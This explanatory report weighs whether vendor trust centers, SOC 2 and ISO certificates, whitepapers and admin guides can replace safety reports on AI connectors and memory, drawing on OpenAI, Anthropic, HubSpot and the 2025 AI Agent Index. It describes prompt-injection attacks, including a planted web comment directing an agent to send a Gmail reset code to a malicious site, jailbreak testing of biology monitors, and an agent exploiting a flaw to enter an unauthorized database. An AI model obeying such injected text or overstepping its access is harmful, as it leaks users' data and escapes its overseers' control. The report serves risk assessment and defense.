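# Can enterprise trust centers and admin documentation stand in for risk reports on AI connectors and memory?

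## What trust centers and feature risk reports contain

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT is a language model with a product built around it. When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a safety report with test results for that model. Developers add many of the product's features later, to a model already in use, and often publish material for business customers instead, such as audit certificates, security whitepapers, pages on how the feature handles data, and instructions for their administrators. Much of this material is in a trust center, a web portal where a vendor keeps its audit reports, security policies and answers to buyers' security questions. Whether it can replace a safety report on the feature depends on what the feature does and what the documents contain.

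### Connectors and memory

A connector lets an assistant read from or act in another service. OpenAI has called its connectors "apps" since December 2025. OpenAI's help page *Connected apps in ChatGPT* gives the example of asking ChatGPT to find a project brief in Google Drive and summarize the next steps. The user doesn't have to paste the brief into the chat, because the model can search any files the connection allows.

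Some connectors also permit write actions, which change something outside the chat, such as sending an email or deleting a file. ChatGPT can ask the user before each step, but users and administrators can relax that rule. The loosest setting lets supported actions run without another confirmation. OpenAI offers it only for eligible apps or accounts and describes it as carrying elevated risk. Eligible users can set a task to run unattended whenever a new Gmail message arrives, so a stranger can start it by sending an email. Apps may also receive details from the user's stored memories, as when a design app asked for a business flyer is sent the fact that the business is dog-walking. The number of ChatGPT apps grew from 122 in December 2025 to 888 by May 2026, according to *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026).

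Memory carries information about a user from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food, which ChatGPT may take into account when the user asks about lunch. Memory can draw on past chats, uploaded files and, on some plans and in some regions, content from connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A connector expands what the model can read and do, and memory can then retain some of what the model reads. A detail from an email read for one task may therefore shape an answer weeks later, and disconnecting the email account does not delete the past conversations that used its content.

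### Four classes of risk

Data protection risk is the risk that someone sees, keeps, moves or trains on data without permission. For example, an assistant might answer an employee's question with lines from a salary file that he has no right to open. In misuse, by contrast, the user deliberately uses the feature to hurt others, for instance by having an assistant compile private details about a person she wants to harass.

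Manipulation can mean that hostile content steers the assistant, or that the assistant unduly influences its own user. The first usually happens through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the assistant will read. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to check a calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. On a web page, the assistant finds a planted comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a malicious site. The second kind would occur if, for example, the assistant drew on a user's remembered worries to push a purchase.

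Autonomous-action risk is the risk that an assistant takes a harmful or unauthorized step by itself, with or without an attacker's involvement. Buying the wrong product is a minor example.

One incident can involve several of these at once. In the restaurant case, hostile text steers the assistant, the assistant takes a step the user never asked for, and private data leaks. Yet the access permissions work as designed, because the user had allowed the assistant to read the mailbox. A vendor can describe its permission system accurately and in full without telling a customer how likely such a leak is.

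### Four kinds of vendor document

OpenAI publishes all four kinds. Only the audit reports and certificates contain formal opinions from outsiders, and they are read mainly by people who vet suppliers for a customer. The central item is usually a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an independent auditor's opinion that chosen security and data controls worked over a set period. The latest one on OpenAI's *Trust Portal* covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy from July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026. Customers must log in to read it, but anyone can read the certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* also lists ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, along with a payment-card standard and a self-assessed entry in a cloud-security registry. On the portal, OpenAI says all this is meant to give customers confidence "in our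 ability to protect your data".

Vendors write security whitepapers for the technical staff who must approve a feature and set it up. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), for example, runs to more than fifty pages, most of them about sign-in, the storage of access credentials, encryption, permissions and logs. Its section on threat mitigations has two paragraphs, both focused on prompt injection. OpenAI writes there that its training methods have "measurably increased resistance" to such attacks, but it doesn't give the measurement. Elsewhere, OpenAI warns administrators who add custom connectors about malicious servers, misleading on-screen interfaces and model errors that could destroy data. The paper ends with a seven-step checklist for administrators and a history of three revisions since November 2025.

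A data-handling page, also written by the vendor, is shorter and has a wider audience, including buyers and privacy officers who will never change the settings. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* states that the company does not train on business customers' data by default and that qualifying organizations can set how long it keeps their data. It also lists the encryption OpenAI uses and the ten countries or regions where eligible customers can store their data. Some pages cover a single family of connectors. OpenAI's page for Google apps explains that information from Gmail, Calendar or Drive may help personalize ChatGPT when memory is on.

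Guides to administrator settings are the vendor's instructions for whoever runs the customer's workspace. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* distinguishes between controls on who may use an app, what the app may do, and when ChatGPT must ask before acting. An administrator can, for example, allow an app to read but not write, and can decide in advance whether actions added to the app later are turned on automatically. Readers need not be security specialists, and OpenAI wrote *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026) for IT staff in schools.

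### A safety report on one feature

In this report, a feature risk report is a published document that names the hazards of one product feature, reports tests of them, and assesses the risk left after safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) comes close to this definition. ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, could operate a remote web browser, run code in a terminal, and use connectors to reach services such as Google Drive. It also ran on a new model, so the card is partly a model report, with standard tests for forbidden content, factual errors, and bias. The product-specific part covers the hazards of prompt injection, mistakes by the agent, and users who ask for harmful tasks.

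For several of these tests, OpenAI also reports scores for Operator, its earlier browsing agent, running on the o3 model. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Hazard | What the agent had to do | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Ignore stray instructions in the visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Prompt injection | Not leak data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
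| Prompt injection | Not go and fetch data in order to leak it | 67% | 75% |
| Agent mistakes | Ask the user before a relevant action | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Harmful tasks | Refuse high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers | 89% | 98% |
| Harmful tasks | Refuse tasks that invade privacy | 98.5% | not given |

The new agent did worse than the old one on four of the five tests that compared them. A buyer could not learn this from a statement that the vendor trains its models to resist attacks. But the prompt injection scores measure only the model's own behavior, without the monitors and filters around it, on cases that OpenAI chose because they were hard. OpenAI also believes the agent asks for confirmation more often than the measured 91%. The rate was higher for the most serious actions: 100% for financial transactions and changes to document permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes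 messages. Some evidence is much more limited, such as the eight manual tests of whether the agent would share sensitive data by mistake, all of which it passed.

OpenAI's listed defenses against prompt injection include training, automated monitors, user confirmations and a "watch mode" that pauses the agent on sensitive sites, such as email or banking, when the user stops watching. OpenAI also restricted the terminal's network access, and it turned memory off at launch so that an injected instruction could not extract what ChatGPT remembered about the user. It thus treated the combination of memory and the agent as a separate risk, which a document on either feature alone could easily omit.

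The longest part of the card deals with misuse of biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. These included two automated monitors in sequence. The first caught 96% of biology-related content. The second, tested on deliberately hard examples, caught about 84% of the material it should have stopped. Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates sent in 179 attempts to get past the defenses, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI patched those or decided on review that the content was allowed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven attacks that worked across many requests, all of which OpenAI patched.

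OpenAI also quizzed people with no background in biology on producing the toxin abrin or anthrax. Average scores on abrin were 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it; on anthrax they were 37.8% and 36.9%. OpenAI concluded that the agent had no large effect, but the study was too small to reliably detect a modest one.

OpenAI accepted that someone might discover an unknown way around the defenses after launch, but concluded from this evidence that the risk was "sufficiently minimized", because such methods are hard to find, users who look for them may lose their accounts, and OpenAI expected to patch publicly discovered ones quickly. It then listed four other remaining risks and gave a reason for accepting each. One was that dangerous details might appear briefly in the agent's visible working before a monitor blocked the final answer.

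A reader can dispute a judgment of this kind because the evidence is next to it. The review *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, published the week after launch, used the system card to conclude that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. But the card is still the developer's account of its own product, even where outsiders did the testing, whereas a SOC 2 report carries an independent auditor's opinion. A product that has one may lack the other. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue hosted at MIT, links to the system card but marks the product's compliance with existing standards as "unsure, likely same as ChatGPT".

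### Five questions for any document

To compare such different documents, one needs a common yardstick. The following one is this reference's own and has no official standing. For each risk, it asks:

1. Does the document name the hazard?
2. Does it describe a control?
3. Does it measure the control's effect?
4. Does it judge the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place?
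5. Does it give a date or an event that will prompt a revision?

A customer document can replace a risk report only to the extent that it answers these questions, and it may do so for some risks but not others. The last three are the hardest to satisfy. OpenAI's phrase about measurably increased resistance does not satisfy the third, since it includes no number or test. In its guide to administrator settings, OpenAI writes that its measures "do not eliminate third-party or prompt-injection risk". OpenAI thus acknowledges a residual risk but does not answer the fourth question, because it doesn't judge how large the risk is or explain why it is acceptable. A revision history does not answer the fifth, because it shows that a vendor has updated a document before but not what will make the vendor update it again.

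The ChatGPT agent card also falls short on some criteria. It covers biological misuse most fully, and there OpenAI judged the remaining risk and promised to revisit the threat analysis as conditions change. For prompt injection, OpenAI identified the risk, described the controls and measured the model's resistance, but it did not publish a figure for the combined defenses or judge the remaining risk. On restoring memory or loosening the terminal restrictions, it wrote only that it "may revisit this in the future". OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs users to ChatGPT Work for longer tasks. The card contains no test for manipulation in the second sense, in which the agent unduly influences the person using it.

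## The view that trust documentation is enough for features

Someone who thinks customer documents are enough for a connector or memory feature can argue that any missing answers are in the model's system card or an auditor's report, or that only the customer can supply them. Vendors express this view mainly through what they offer, and buyers through what they ask for. Five arguments support it, and each depends on a checkable factual claim.

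### Inheritance

A new feature usually runs on a model that already has a system card, inside a platform whose controls an auditor has examined. If the feature keeps those controls and gives the model no dangerous new ability, a full report on it would mostly repeat the existing documentation. The vendor then needs to document only what is new, such as the permissions a connector requests.

In its app whitepaper, OpenAI makes the platform half of this argument. Apps work in ChatGPT, in the coding assistant Codex and through OpenAI's programming interface, and any further products that support them "will inherit the same admin and security controls". This promise applies only once a product is generally available to enterprise customers, so it excludes trial versions. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) makes a similar claim about agents shared by a team, which can run on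 a schedule and act in connected tools. These agents "inherit the broader ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu control plane", which includes sign-in, user roles and app permissions. Inherited controls save buyers work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude assistant, advertises in *Claude Enterprise* that a company can run its products Claude Code and Claude Cowork "under one procurement and security review".

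OpenAI's whitepaper also lists exceptions. The settings for custom connectors in ChatGPT do not directly govern Codex on a developer's own machine. Customers who hold their own encryption keys cannot yet use apps that copy content into a search index, and OpenAI's agreement for handling US health data does not yet cover apps. Defenders of the documents can cite these exceptions as a strength, since an administrator who reads them learns where features stop inheriting existing protections.

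The argument assumes that controls and test results from before a feature existed still hold after the feature is added. A customer can check the controls one setting at a time. For the model's behavior, this means assuming that a model tested without access to a mailbox will act as safely once it has access.

### Context

The harm a connector can do depends on what it connects to. An assistant could do far more damage if it can send email from the finance department than if it can only read a folder of public brochures. The vendor doesn't know what access a customer has granted, so it cannot judge the residual risk. On this argument, the most useful thing it can publish is a clear account of the settings, with advice on how to test them.

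In its overview of workspace agents, OpenAI writes that the "practical data boundary" depends on the source system's permissions, each app's access, the actions the administrator has enabled and how users sign in. The connection an agent uses can also depend on where people use it. In ChatGPT, an agent can use the connection of the person asking. In the workplace chat service Slack, it generally uses one shared connection, because Slack cannot pause to have each person sign in. Someone who asks the same question in both places may therefore get answers drawn from different files.

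Some controls also need facts that only the customer has. Administrators can let an email tool send only to approved domains, but they have to decide which domains to trust. The OpenAI whitepaper advises them to start with a pilot group whose members have different access rights, have several members run the same prompts, and confirm that each sees only what they are entitled to see. OpenAI's data processing addendum (2025) also makes the customer contractually responsible for certain configurations, including how long to keep data.

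The customer almost certainly knows more about its own data and permissions than the vendor does. But the argument holds only if the vendor can't measure anything useful without that knowledge. If some of the risk is much the same for every customer, such as how often the model obeys an instruction hidden in an email, the vendor could test for it and publish the results.

### Independence

An outside auditor writes a SOC 2 report, while the developer writes its own system card. A cautious buyer may therefore prefer the SOC 2 report, even though it covers a narrower subject.

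Vendors stress that outsiders review their controls. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) describes security and privacy controls that "independent auditors assess against applicable compliance frameworks". OpenAI's *Security measures* provides for a yearly outside audit and for penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the service, at least once a year. Outside review only partly distinguishes these documents from system cards, since outsiders did some of the testing for the ChatGPT agent card.

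This argument depends on whether the controls that auditors check would prevent the harm. An independent audit of who can open a database is little use to a buyer worried about hidden instructions in a supplier's email.

### Accountability

A buyer who can't give full attention to both a contract and a safety report should favor the contract, because the buyer can enforce its promises and the report may not contain any.

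The binding duties are fairly specific. Under the addendum, OpenAI must process personal data only on the customer's instructions and report a breach "without undue delay". It remains liable for its subcontractors, within the contract's general limits on liability. Where data protection law requires it, the customer may audit OpenAI once a year at the customer's expense, although OpenAI can sometimes provide a summary of existing audit reports instead. OpenAI's *Business terms* require it to maintain an information security program. Anthropic promises to email customers when it changes its commercial terms, its data processing addendum or its usage policy.

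Developers' safety policies commit them to much less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks on 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%, and many commitments were missing or vague. Developers can also change these policies unilaterally. When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0, the LessWrong essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that the company had broken promises on which many people had based important decisions. However, these policies apply to whole companies, so they are only indirect evidence about reports on a model or feature. A system card mostly records completed tests, and readers can use those results even if the card contains no commitments.

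Accountability is an advantage only if the vendor's duties cover the harm in question. The addendum covers only personal data, so it would not apply if an assistant with all the necessary permissions deleted a folder of engineering drawings. In a 2025 copy of the services agreement with OpenAI, the customer is responsible for all activities under its account.

### Speed and secrecy

ChatGPT gained roughly five new apps a day between December 2025 and May 2026. OpenAI could hardly have written a report like the ChatGPT agent card for each one. A vendor can update a help page the same day it changes a setting, and a current page may protect customers better than a thorough report on an old version.

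In the June 2026 revision of its whitepaper, OpenAI added a section on plugins and removed one on an agent-building tool it had withdrawn. It also noted that the GitHub app now respects domain claiming, a control that stops employees from linking company accounts to personal ChatGPT accounts. The app did not do this when the whitepaper was first released. But the previous revision was from December 2025, so the whitepaper had gone about six months without an update. The argument from speed holds only if vendors revise their documents when the features change.

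Detailed test results might show attackers which methods work, so they may belong behind a login, under a confidentiality agreement. Vendors already handle some security evidence this way. OpenAI provides only summary details of its penetration tests, on request, and anyone who opens its *SOC 2 Report* on a Salesforce compliance site must first accept binding confidentiality terms. The case for secrecy depends on whether buyers can learn what they need without attackers learning something useful too. It is plausible that they can't for the text of a working attack, but less so for an overall success rate, which OpenAI published for ChatGPT agent.

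### What a procurement body asked for

The US government's FedRAMP program authorizes cloud services for federal agencies. In August 2025, it began prioritizing AI assistants for routine use by federal workers (FedRAMP, 2025). To qualify, a service needed business features such as single sign-on, role-based access and real-time analytics, and had to guarantee that customer data would be separated and protected. It also needed demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. It had to be available through a government purchasing schedule and able to meet FedRAMP's security requirements within two months. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list.

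None of the 2025 conditions requires a report on how the assistant behaves. A year earlier, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, had announced a priority scheme that would assess AI services by their model cards (*Making access to AI a priority*, 2024). Model cards describe a service's intended uses and limitations. The 2025 conditions show that a very large buyer could set priorities for AI assistants without asking for a safety report. But they decide only which services FedRAMP reviews first, so they don't prove that the government considers behavior unimportant.

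### The banks and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Large banks went further and helped to design the assurance they wanted. They sought access to Anthropic's most capable models, which the company calls Mythos-class, and a dispute arose over data retention. Regulated firms generally wanted zero data retention, which means the vendor discards prompts and responses after processing them. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company would instead keep them for 30 days on every platform that offered these models, starting June 9, 2026. Its reason was that serious misuse can be spread across many sessions and accounts that each look harmless alone.

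Anthropic's trust center included a white paper on the threats to the retained data and the privacy controls around it, but many regulated firms still could not use the models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that letting another company hold their data meant notifying their own customers, reworking contracts and satisfying internal rules on sensitive material. A better description of the existing system would not have helped these firms, because they needed a different one.

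Anthropic announced one in September 2026. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that the company is working with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, defined what a globally important bank would need. The center's president, Scott DePasquale, summarized their work as four questions.

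| What the banks wanted settled | What Anthropic offered |
|---|---|
| Who holds the data | The customer, in its own cloud storage |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The customer |
| What automated review can see | A rolling window of the customer's traffic, of unstated length |
| When a person may look | The customer's staff handle alerts; no review by Anthropic employees |

Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's security chief, publicly defended the result: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the launch of the public beta in November, where Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, said that balancing data control with model safety is critical to the adoption of advanced AI in security-sensitive organizations. When the monitoring finds a suspicious pattern, it creates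 a "Safety Case", an alert without prompts or responses that the customer's security team can investigate.

OpenAI also responded to such demands. In August, its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system similar to Anthropic's after customers asked for predictability about how OpenAI would protect their content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's 30-day rule. One difference between the systems is that OpenAI itself receives a limited signal about the type and severity of suspected misuse and can act on it, while Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer. Alerting the customer works well if an employee or a thief is abusing the account, but less well if the customer is the abuser.

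The banks' four questions all concern data protection. The monitoring covers more, because Anthropic wanted to detect misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. According to Pogorelec, it can also help identify risks from autonomous actions, such as an agent exploiting a software flaw to enter a database its user never meant it to enter. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention prompt injection or undue influence on users.

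The strongest point in this case for relying on trust documentation is that customers receive evidence about their own use of the models, which no public report could give them. But they received it by negotiating a new safeguard, and Help Net Security notes that the design reflects feedback from a self-selected group of large buyers. Anthropic also did not say in its announcement what share of misuse the monitoring catches. The company planned to support Claude Enterprise, its workplace assistant with connections to internal systems, but Pogorelec lists only developer and cloud platforms for the November beta.

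## The view that the main risks go undocumented

Critics argue that vendors routinely leave the main risks of their AI products out of their published documents. Their best evidence comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what developers had made public about 30 AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with limited human involvement).

### How the Index works

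The researchers, from Cambridge, MIT, Harvard and other institutions, began with 95 candidates and kept the 30 that met their criteria. An agent had to work through several steps by itself, be able to change things on a computer, and handle general tasks without much setup. It also had to be prominent, for instance because its developer was worth at least $1 billion. Twelve are chat products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Five mainly operate a browser or a device, and 13 are enterprise platforms, on which businesses automate their own work.

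The Index rates whole agents, so it has no separate entries for connectors or memory. But most of the agents depend on connections to other services, and 20 of the 30 support the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to outside tools. One field describes each agent's memory, but none of the safety fields is specific to memory.

Each agent has 45 fields, for 1,350 in all. Seven of the researchers filled them in, each handling the same topics for every agent, and a second person reviewed each entry. They used only public information available by December 31, 2025, including trust center material, and ran no tests. They wrote "None found" where they found nothing, and "None" only where they had confirmed that something did not exist. They emailed draft entries to the companies on December 12 and accepted corrections until January 11.

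Under their rules, tests of the underlying model did not normally count as tests of the agent, and general compliance audits did not count as third-party testing. A vendor that relied on its model supplier's system card and its own SOC 2 report could therefore end up with both testing fields empty.

### Certificates are common and safety results are rare

| What the researchers could not find | Agents, out of 30 |
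|---|---|
| Any compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 | 5 |
| A company framework for AI safety | 10 |
| Information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Internal safety results | 25 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 26 |

Four of the five agents without a documented compliance standard came from Chinese companies, which may comply with standards without saying so publicly. Of the 25 agents from companies based elsewhere, 24 had a documented standard.

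Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, containment, the types of risk evaluated, internal results, third-party testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting security flaws, and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety entries were empty. The empty share was 66% for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Publicly available safety information was scarcest for the products sold to businesses, the main audience for trust centers.

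These percentages are only a rough measure. An empty entry for known incidents may mean that nothing went wrong, and completed entries may contain very little, since they average 14 words in the Index.

The count of four system cards may be too high. The four agents are ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues say that only two agents, one of them ChatGPT agent, have a dedicated card. Their entry for Claude Code cites the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, so even the best-documented product's information came partly from a report on a model rather than on the product itself.

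More autonomous agents were not much better documented. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents showed the highest levels of autonomy, and only four of those 13 came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Some enterprise agents become more autonomous after setup. A person configures them step by step, but a new email or database change can then start them with nobody involved.

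### The case of HubSpot Breeze

HubSpot sells marketing, sales and customer service software. Its Breeze agents answer customers' questions and contact sales prospects, among other tasks. Staufer and colleagues chose Breeze as their example of an enterprise product and found its safety disclosure typical of the group.

A HubSpot customer creates an agent by filling in a template. By default, a person must approve the agent's actions, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. The researchers rated these automatic agents at the highest of five autonomy levels, where the user can only observe, and found no documented way to stop one. However, HubSpot's Breeze works mostly within the customer's own databases and tools, which limits the damage it can do elsewhere.

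HubSpot's public evidence of safety was mostly claims of compliance with SOC 2, EU privacy law and US health-privacy law. The company also said it used Purple Llama, a set of safety tools from Meta, to protect the model, and it named Packetlabs as the security firm that had carried out a penetration test. But according to Staufer and colleagues, HubSpot published neither the test's method nor its results, so a buyer could not tell whether the testers had tried hidden instructions on an agent or whether any had worked. The researchers list only three agents with documented third-party testing, and HubSpot's Breeze is not one of them.

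HubSpot promises "everything you need to complete your security review" on its *Trust Center*. One page there, *Breeze Agents*, covers 14 agents, each with a short description, a data-flow diagram, and a set of controls matched to three public frameworks for AI risk and security. For the agent that answers customers, HubSpot lists data protection controls such as zero data retention by the model and a ban on using customer data to train third-party models. A buyer can see from the matching which recognized concern a control addresses, but not how well the control works, and the page has no test results. Since this agent talks to the public, a buyer might reasonably want to know how often someone can talk it into breaking the company's rules.

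Accounts of the penetration test conflict. The Index paper says that HubSpot provided no results. *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, a rating of the product by the security company Adversa AI, reports that Packetlabs found low overall risk but that HubSpot had not fully fixed prompt injection. It cites the Index's own online entry on Breeze for the prompt injection finding. Adversa's page also gives two different overall scores for Breeze, 4.01 and 2.93, so it is weak evidence. If Adversa is right, more was public than the paper suggests, including an unresolved weakness in how the agents behave.

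Packetlabs describes HubSpot's main objective in their work together as keeping customer data confidential and ensuring good access control. If the Breeze test had the same objective, even a full report might contain little about an agent that has proper access but uses it badly.

Other vendors' documents vary. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* for an AI sales agent "does not contain details of vulnerabilities or findings". Salesforce refers readers to its SOC 2 report for an outside assessment of how it handles vulnerabilities. By contrast, Okta (2026), which sells sign-in software, published a model card for a security agent with a section on how the model could fail, including through false information, bias and harmful content. Okta also discloses that the agent gives worse advice on new kinds of attack if the right response is not on its predefined list. The model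 card shows that enterprise vendors can write about more than data protection if they choose to.

Vendors could also publish measurements without knowing each customer's setup. The software review site G2 tested HubSpot's customer service agent four times on a standard set of 50 tasks. The agent passed an average of 18.5 tasks per run, and a language model scored its answers at 69% for compliance with policy. G2 was testing quality rather than safety, but a vendor could run a standard set of safety tests the same way.

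### The charge of safety-washing

Staufer and colleagues conclude that enterprise vendors define safety mainly as compliance and data security. The large model developers focus more on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse, but they usually test the model rather than the products that other companies build on it. An enterprise agent can therefore go without published tests, from either company, of how the model behaves with the vendor's tools.

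The researchers call this pattern a weaker form of "safety-washing", or making a product look safer than the evidence shows. In the weaker form, companies publish high-level frameworks but are selective about the evidence needed to assess the risk, which they can do without saying anything false.

The charge rests partly on a comparison with capability benchmarks, which companies use to show what their agents can do. Developers reported benchmark scores for nine of the 30 agents and internal safety results for five, which is not a large difference. The contrast with certificates is much larger, since 25 agents had a documented compliance standard. But an information security certificate misleads only readers who take it as evidence of something else. The charge is fairer where a vendor uses data protection to support a broader claim. For example, under the heading "AI you can understand and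 verify", HubSpot tells customers that they can know "exactly how your data is being used", but customers may also want to understand and verify what the AI does.

Staufer and colleagues also object that vendors leave much of the safety work to customers. Seven of the 13 enterprise agents had documented options for setting up guardrails, but no documented containment if the guardrails failed. In the copy of the paper on the Index's website, they cite Breeze as an example of how this can lead to "safety delegation". In another version, they omit that phrase and add that the arrangement can also lead to more robust solutions. In both versions, they concede that a vendor cannot foresee every use of its platform, which is the main premise of the argument that only customers can judge the risk. But they add that customers cannot inspect the model's behavior. On their account, neither side can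 assess the risk alone, so good instructions for administrators are not enough.

They also argue that a model's safety report is not enough to cover the features built on it. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, lead author Leon Staufer criticized developers who "tick the AI safety box" with information about the underlying model but disclose little about the agents that run on it. He argued that the behaviors that matter for safety come from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model. If so, a connector or a memory feature could change the risk even when the model stays the same. OpenAI acted on a similar concern when it launched ChatGPT agent with memory turned off. The Index cannot show how often this happens, because it compares documents rather than how agents behave with and without a feature.

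### A bank's complaint about annual checks

Some buyers have also criticized compliance paperwork. In April 2025, JPMorganChase's chief information security officer, Patrick Opet, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers*. He wrote that several of the bank's suppliers had suffered security incidents over the previous three years, and that the bank had cut some of them off while it dealt with the threat. He blamed competition that rewarded new features over security, and argued that suppliers should provide "continuous, demonstrable evidence that controls are working effectively" instead of relying on annual compliance checks.

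One of Opet's examples is close to a connector. An AI service that organizes calendars links directly to a company's email through a read-only role and an access token, a digital key that lets one service into another. The service may save time, but an attacker who takes it over can read the same confidential messages, even though the read-only role prevents sending or deleting them. His broader point was that companies used to keep their internal systems behind several barriers, and such links replace those barriers with trust in one supplier.

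SC Media's *Why JP Morgan Chase’s Patrick Opet’s letter at RSAC hit a nerve* describes the letter as voicing a frustration many security leaders share. The letter is evidence that a sophisticated buyer found yearly attestations inadequate even for security, their central purpose. Opet wanted proof that controls work, safer default settings, and designs that leave customers in charge of their data, such as running a supplier's software in the customer's own cloud. The banks that later negotiated with Anthropic obtained something similar for their logs. Opet did not ask for reports on how AI models behave, so his letter supports the complaint about evidence more than the complaint about subject matter.

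### What an empty field can prove

Defenders of the vendors can reply that vendors may have tested for these risks without publishing the results. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed internal evaluations. A large buyer with access to a vendor's confidential documents may also have seen evidence that the researchers could not, so the risks may be documented for that buyer. However, private tests do not help small businesses or outside researchers, who cannot challenge the vendor's conclusions.

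The low response rate is harder to interpret. By publication, 23% of the companies had replied in any form, and the researchers had received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. A company with good safety evidence could easily have pointed to it, but the month for replies included the year-end holidays, and a company may ignore an academic survey for many reasons. The lack of replies also means that the people who know the products best never substantively checked most entries. The researchers still accept corrections through an online form.

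The survey also covers a fast-changing market. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent, one of the four products the survey credits with a system card. The survey describes Breeze as supporting only OpenAI's models, but Adversa's later profile also lists one from Anthropic. The researchers selected prominent agents, so their percentages may not hold for smaller vendors.

Most importantly, the Index did not test any agents, so it cannot show that products with empty fields are more dangerous. Full documentation does not make a product safe either. Claude Code has entries in all eight safety fields, and one of them records its use in a cyber-espionage campaign. Well-known products may also have more recorded incidents because more people examine them.

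Evidence of how agents behave has to come from other work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested three agents on 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer support and office work. Among other things, they checked whether each agent considered who would receive information, shared no more than necessary, and stayed within its permitted access. No agent completed all 12 tasks both correctly and safely. The institutes used their own software around the models and had language models grade the results, so the findings do not apply directly to any vendor's product. The tasks involved no attacker and tested for data leakage, the kind of harm that trust centers address most fully.

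## The view that certification should be extended to AI behavior

The Singapore and Korean institutes tested models inside their own software. An outside tester could test a vendor's actual product, repeat the tests every few months, and put the results in the trust center beside the SOC 2 report. People who favor this approach agree with the critics that most certificates provide little information about how an AI behaves. But they want to keep the format because buyers already know how to use it and an outsider has to sign off. The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that "when the standards don't exist, organizations are left to improvise, usually poorly". Its author belongs to the consortium behind AIUC-1, a new certification for AI agents, and lists JPMorgan, HubSpot and Salesforce among the other members.

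Vendors can already choose from several AI certifications. They differ mainly in whether anyone tests the product.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a management system

A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines an organization uses to run part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI in this way, and ISO, the international standards body, intends it for any organization that develops, provides or uses AI products. The standard requires an organization to assess how its AI systems affect matters such as safety and fairness, monitor its performance, audit itself and correct what goes wrong, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Information technology*. An accredited certification body then audits the organization in two stages, issues a certificate and returns periodically for further checks, according to *ISO 42001 explained* by DQS, which is one such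 body.

The standard sets no minimum requirement for how a product behaves. Two companies that run the required process could both be certified even if one's assistant obeys 1% of hidden instructions and the other's obeys 30%. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* says such standards focus "primarily on organisational practices and processes", and contrasts them with the EU's AI Act, which deals with the safety of individual AI systems. The process still has some value because a company that must assess the impact of its AI systems has a regular occasion to consider what a mailbox connector could do, and its auditor can object if it has no procedure for doing so.

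OpenAI says its ISO/IEC 42001 management system covers its models and its consumer and business products. Its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is narrower and covers its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. Connectors and memory in an ordinary consumer account therefore appear to fall within the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, although OpenAI describes its scope in one sentence and does not mention individual features.

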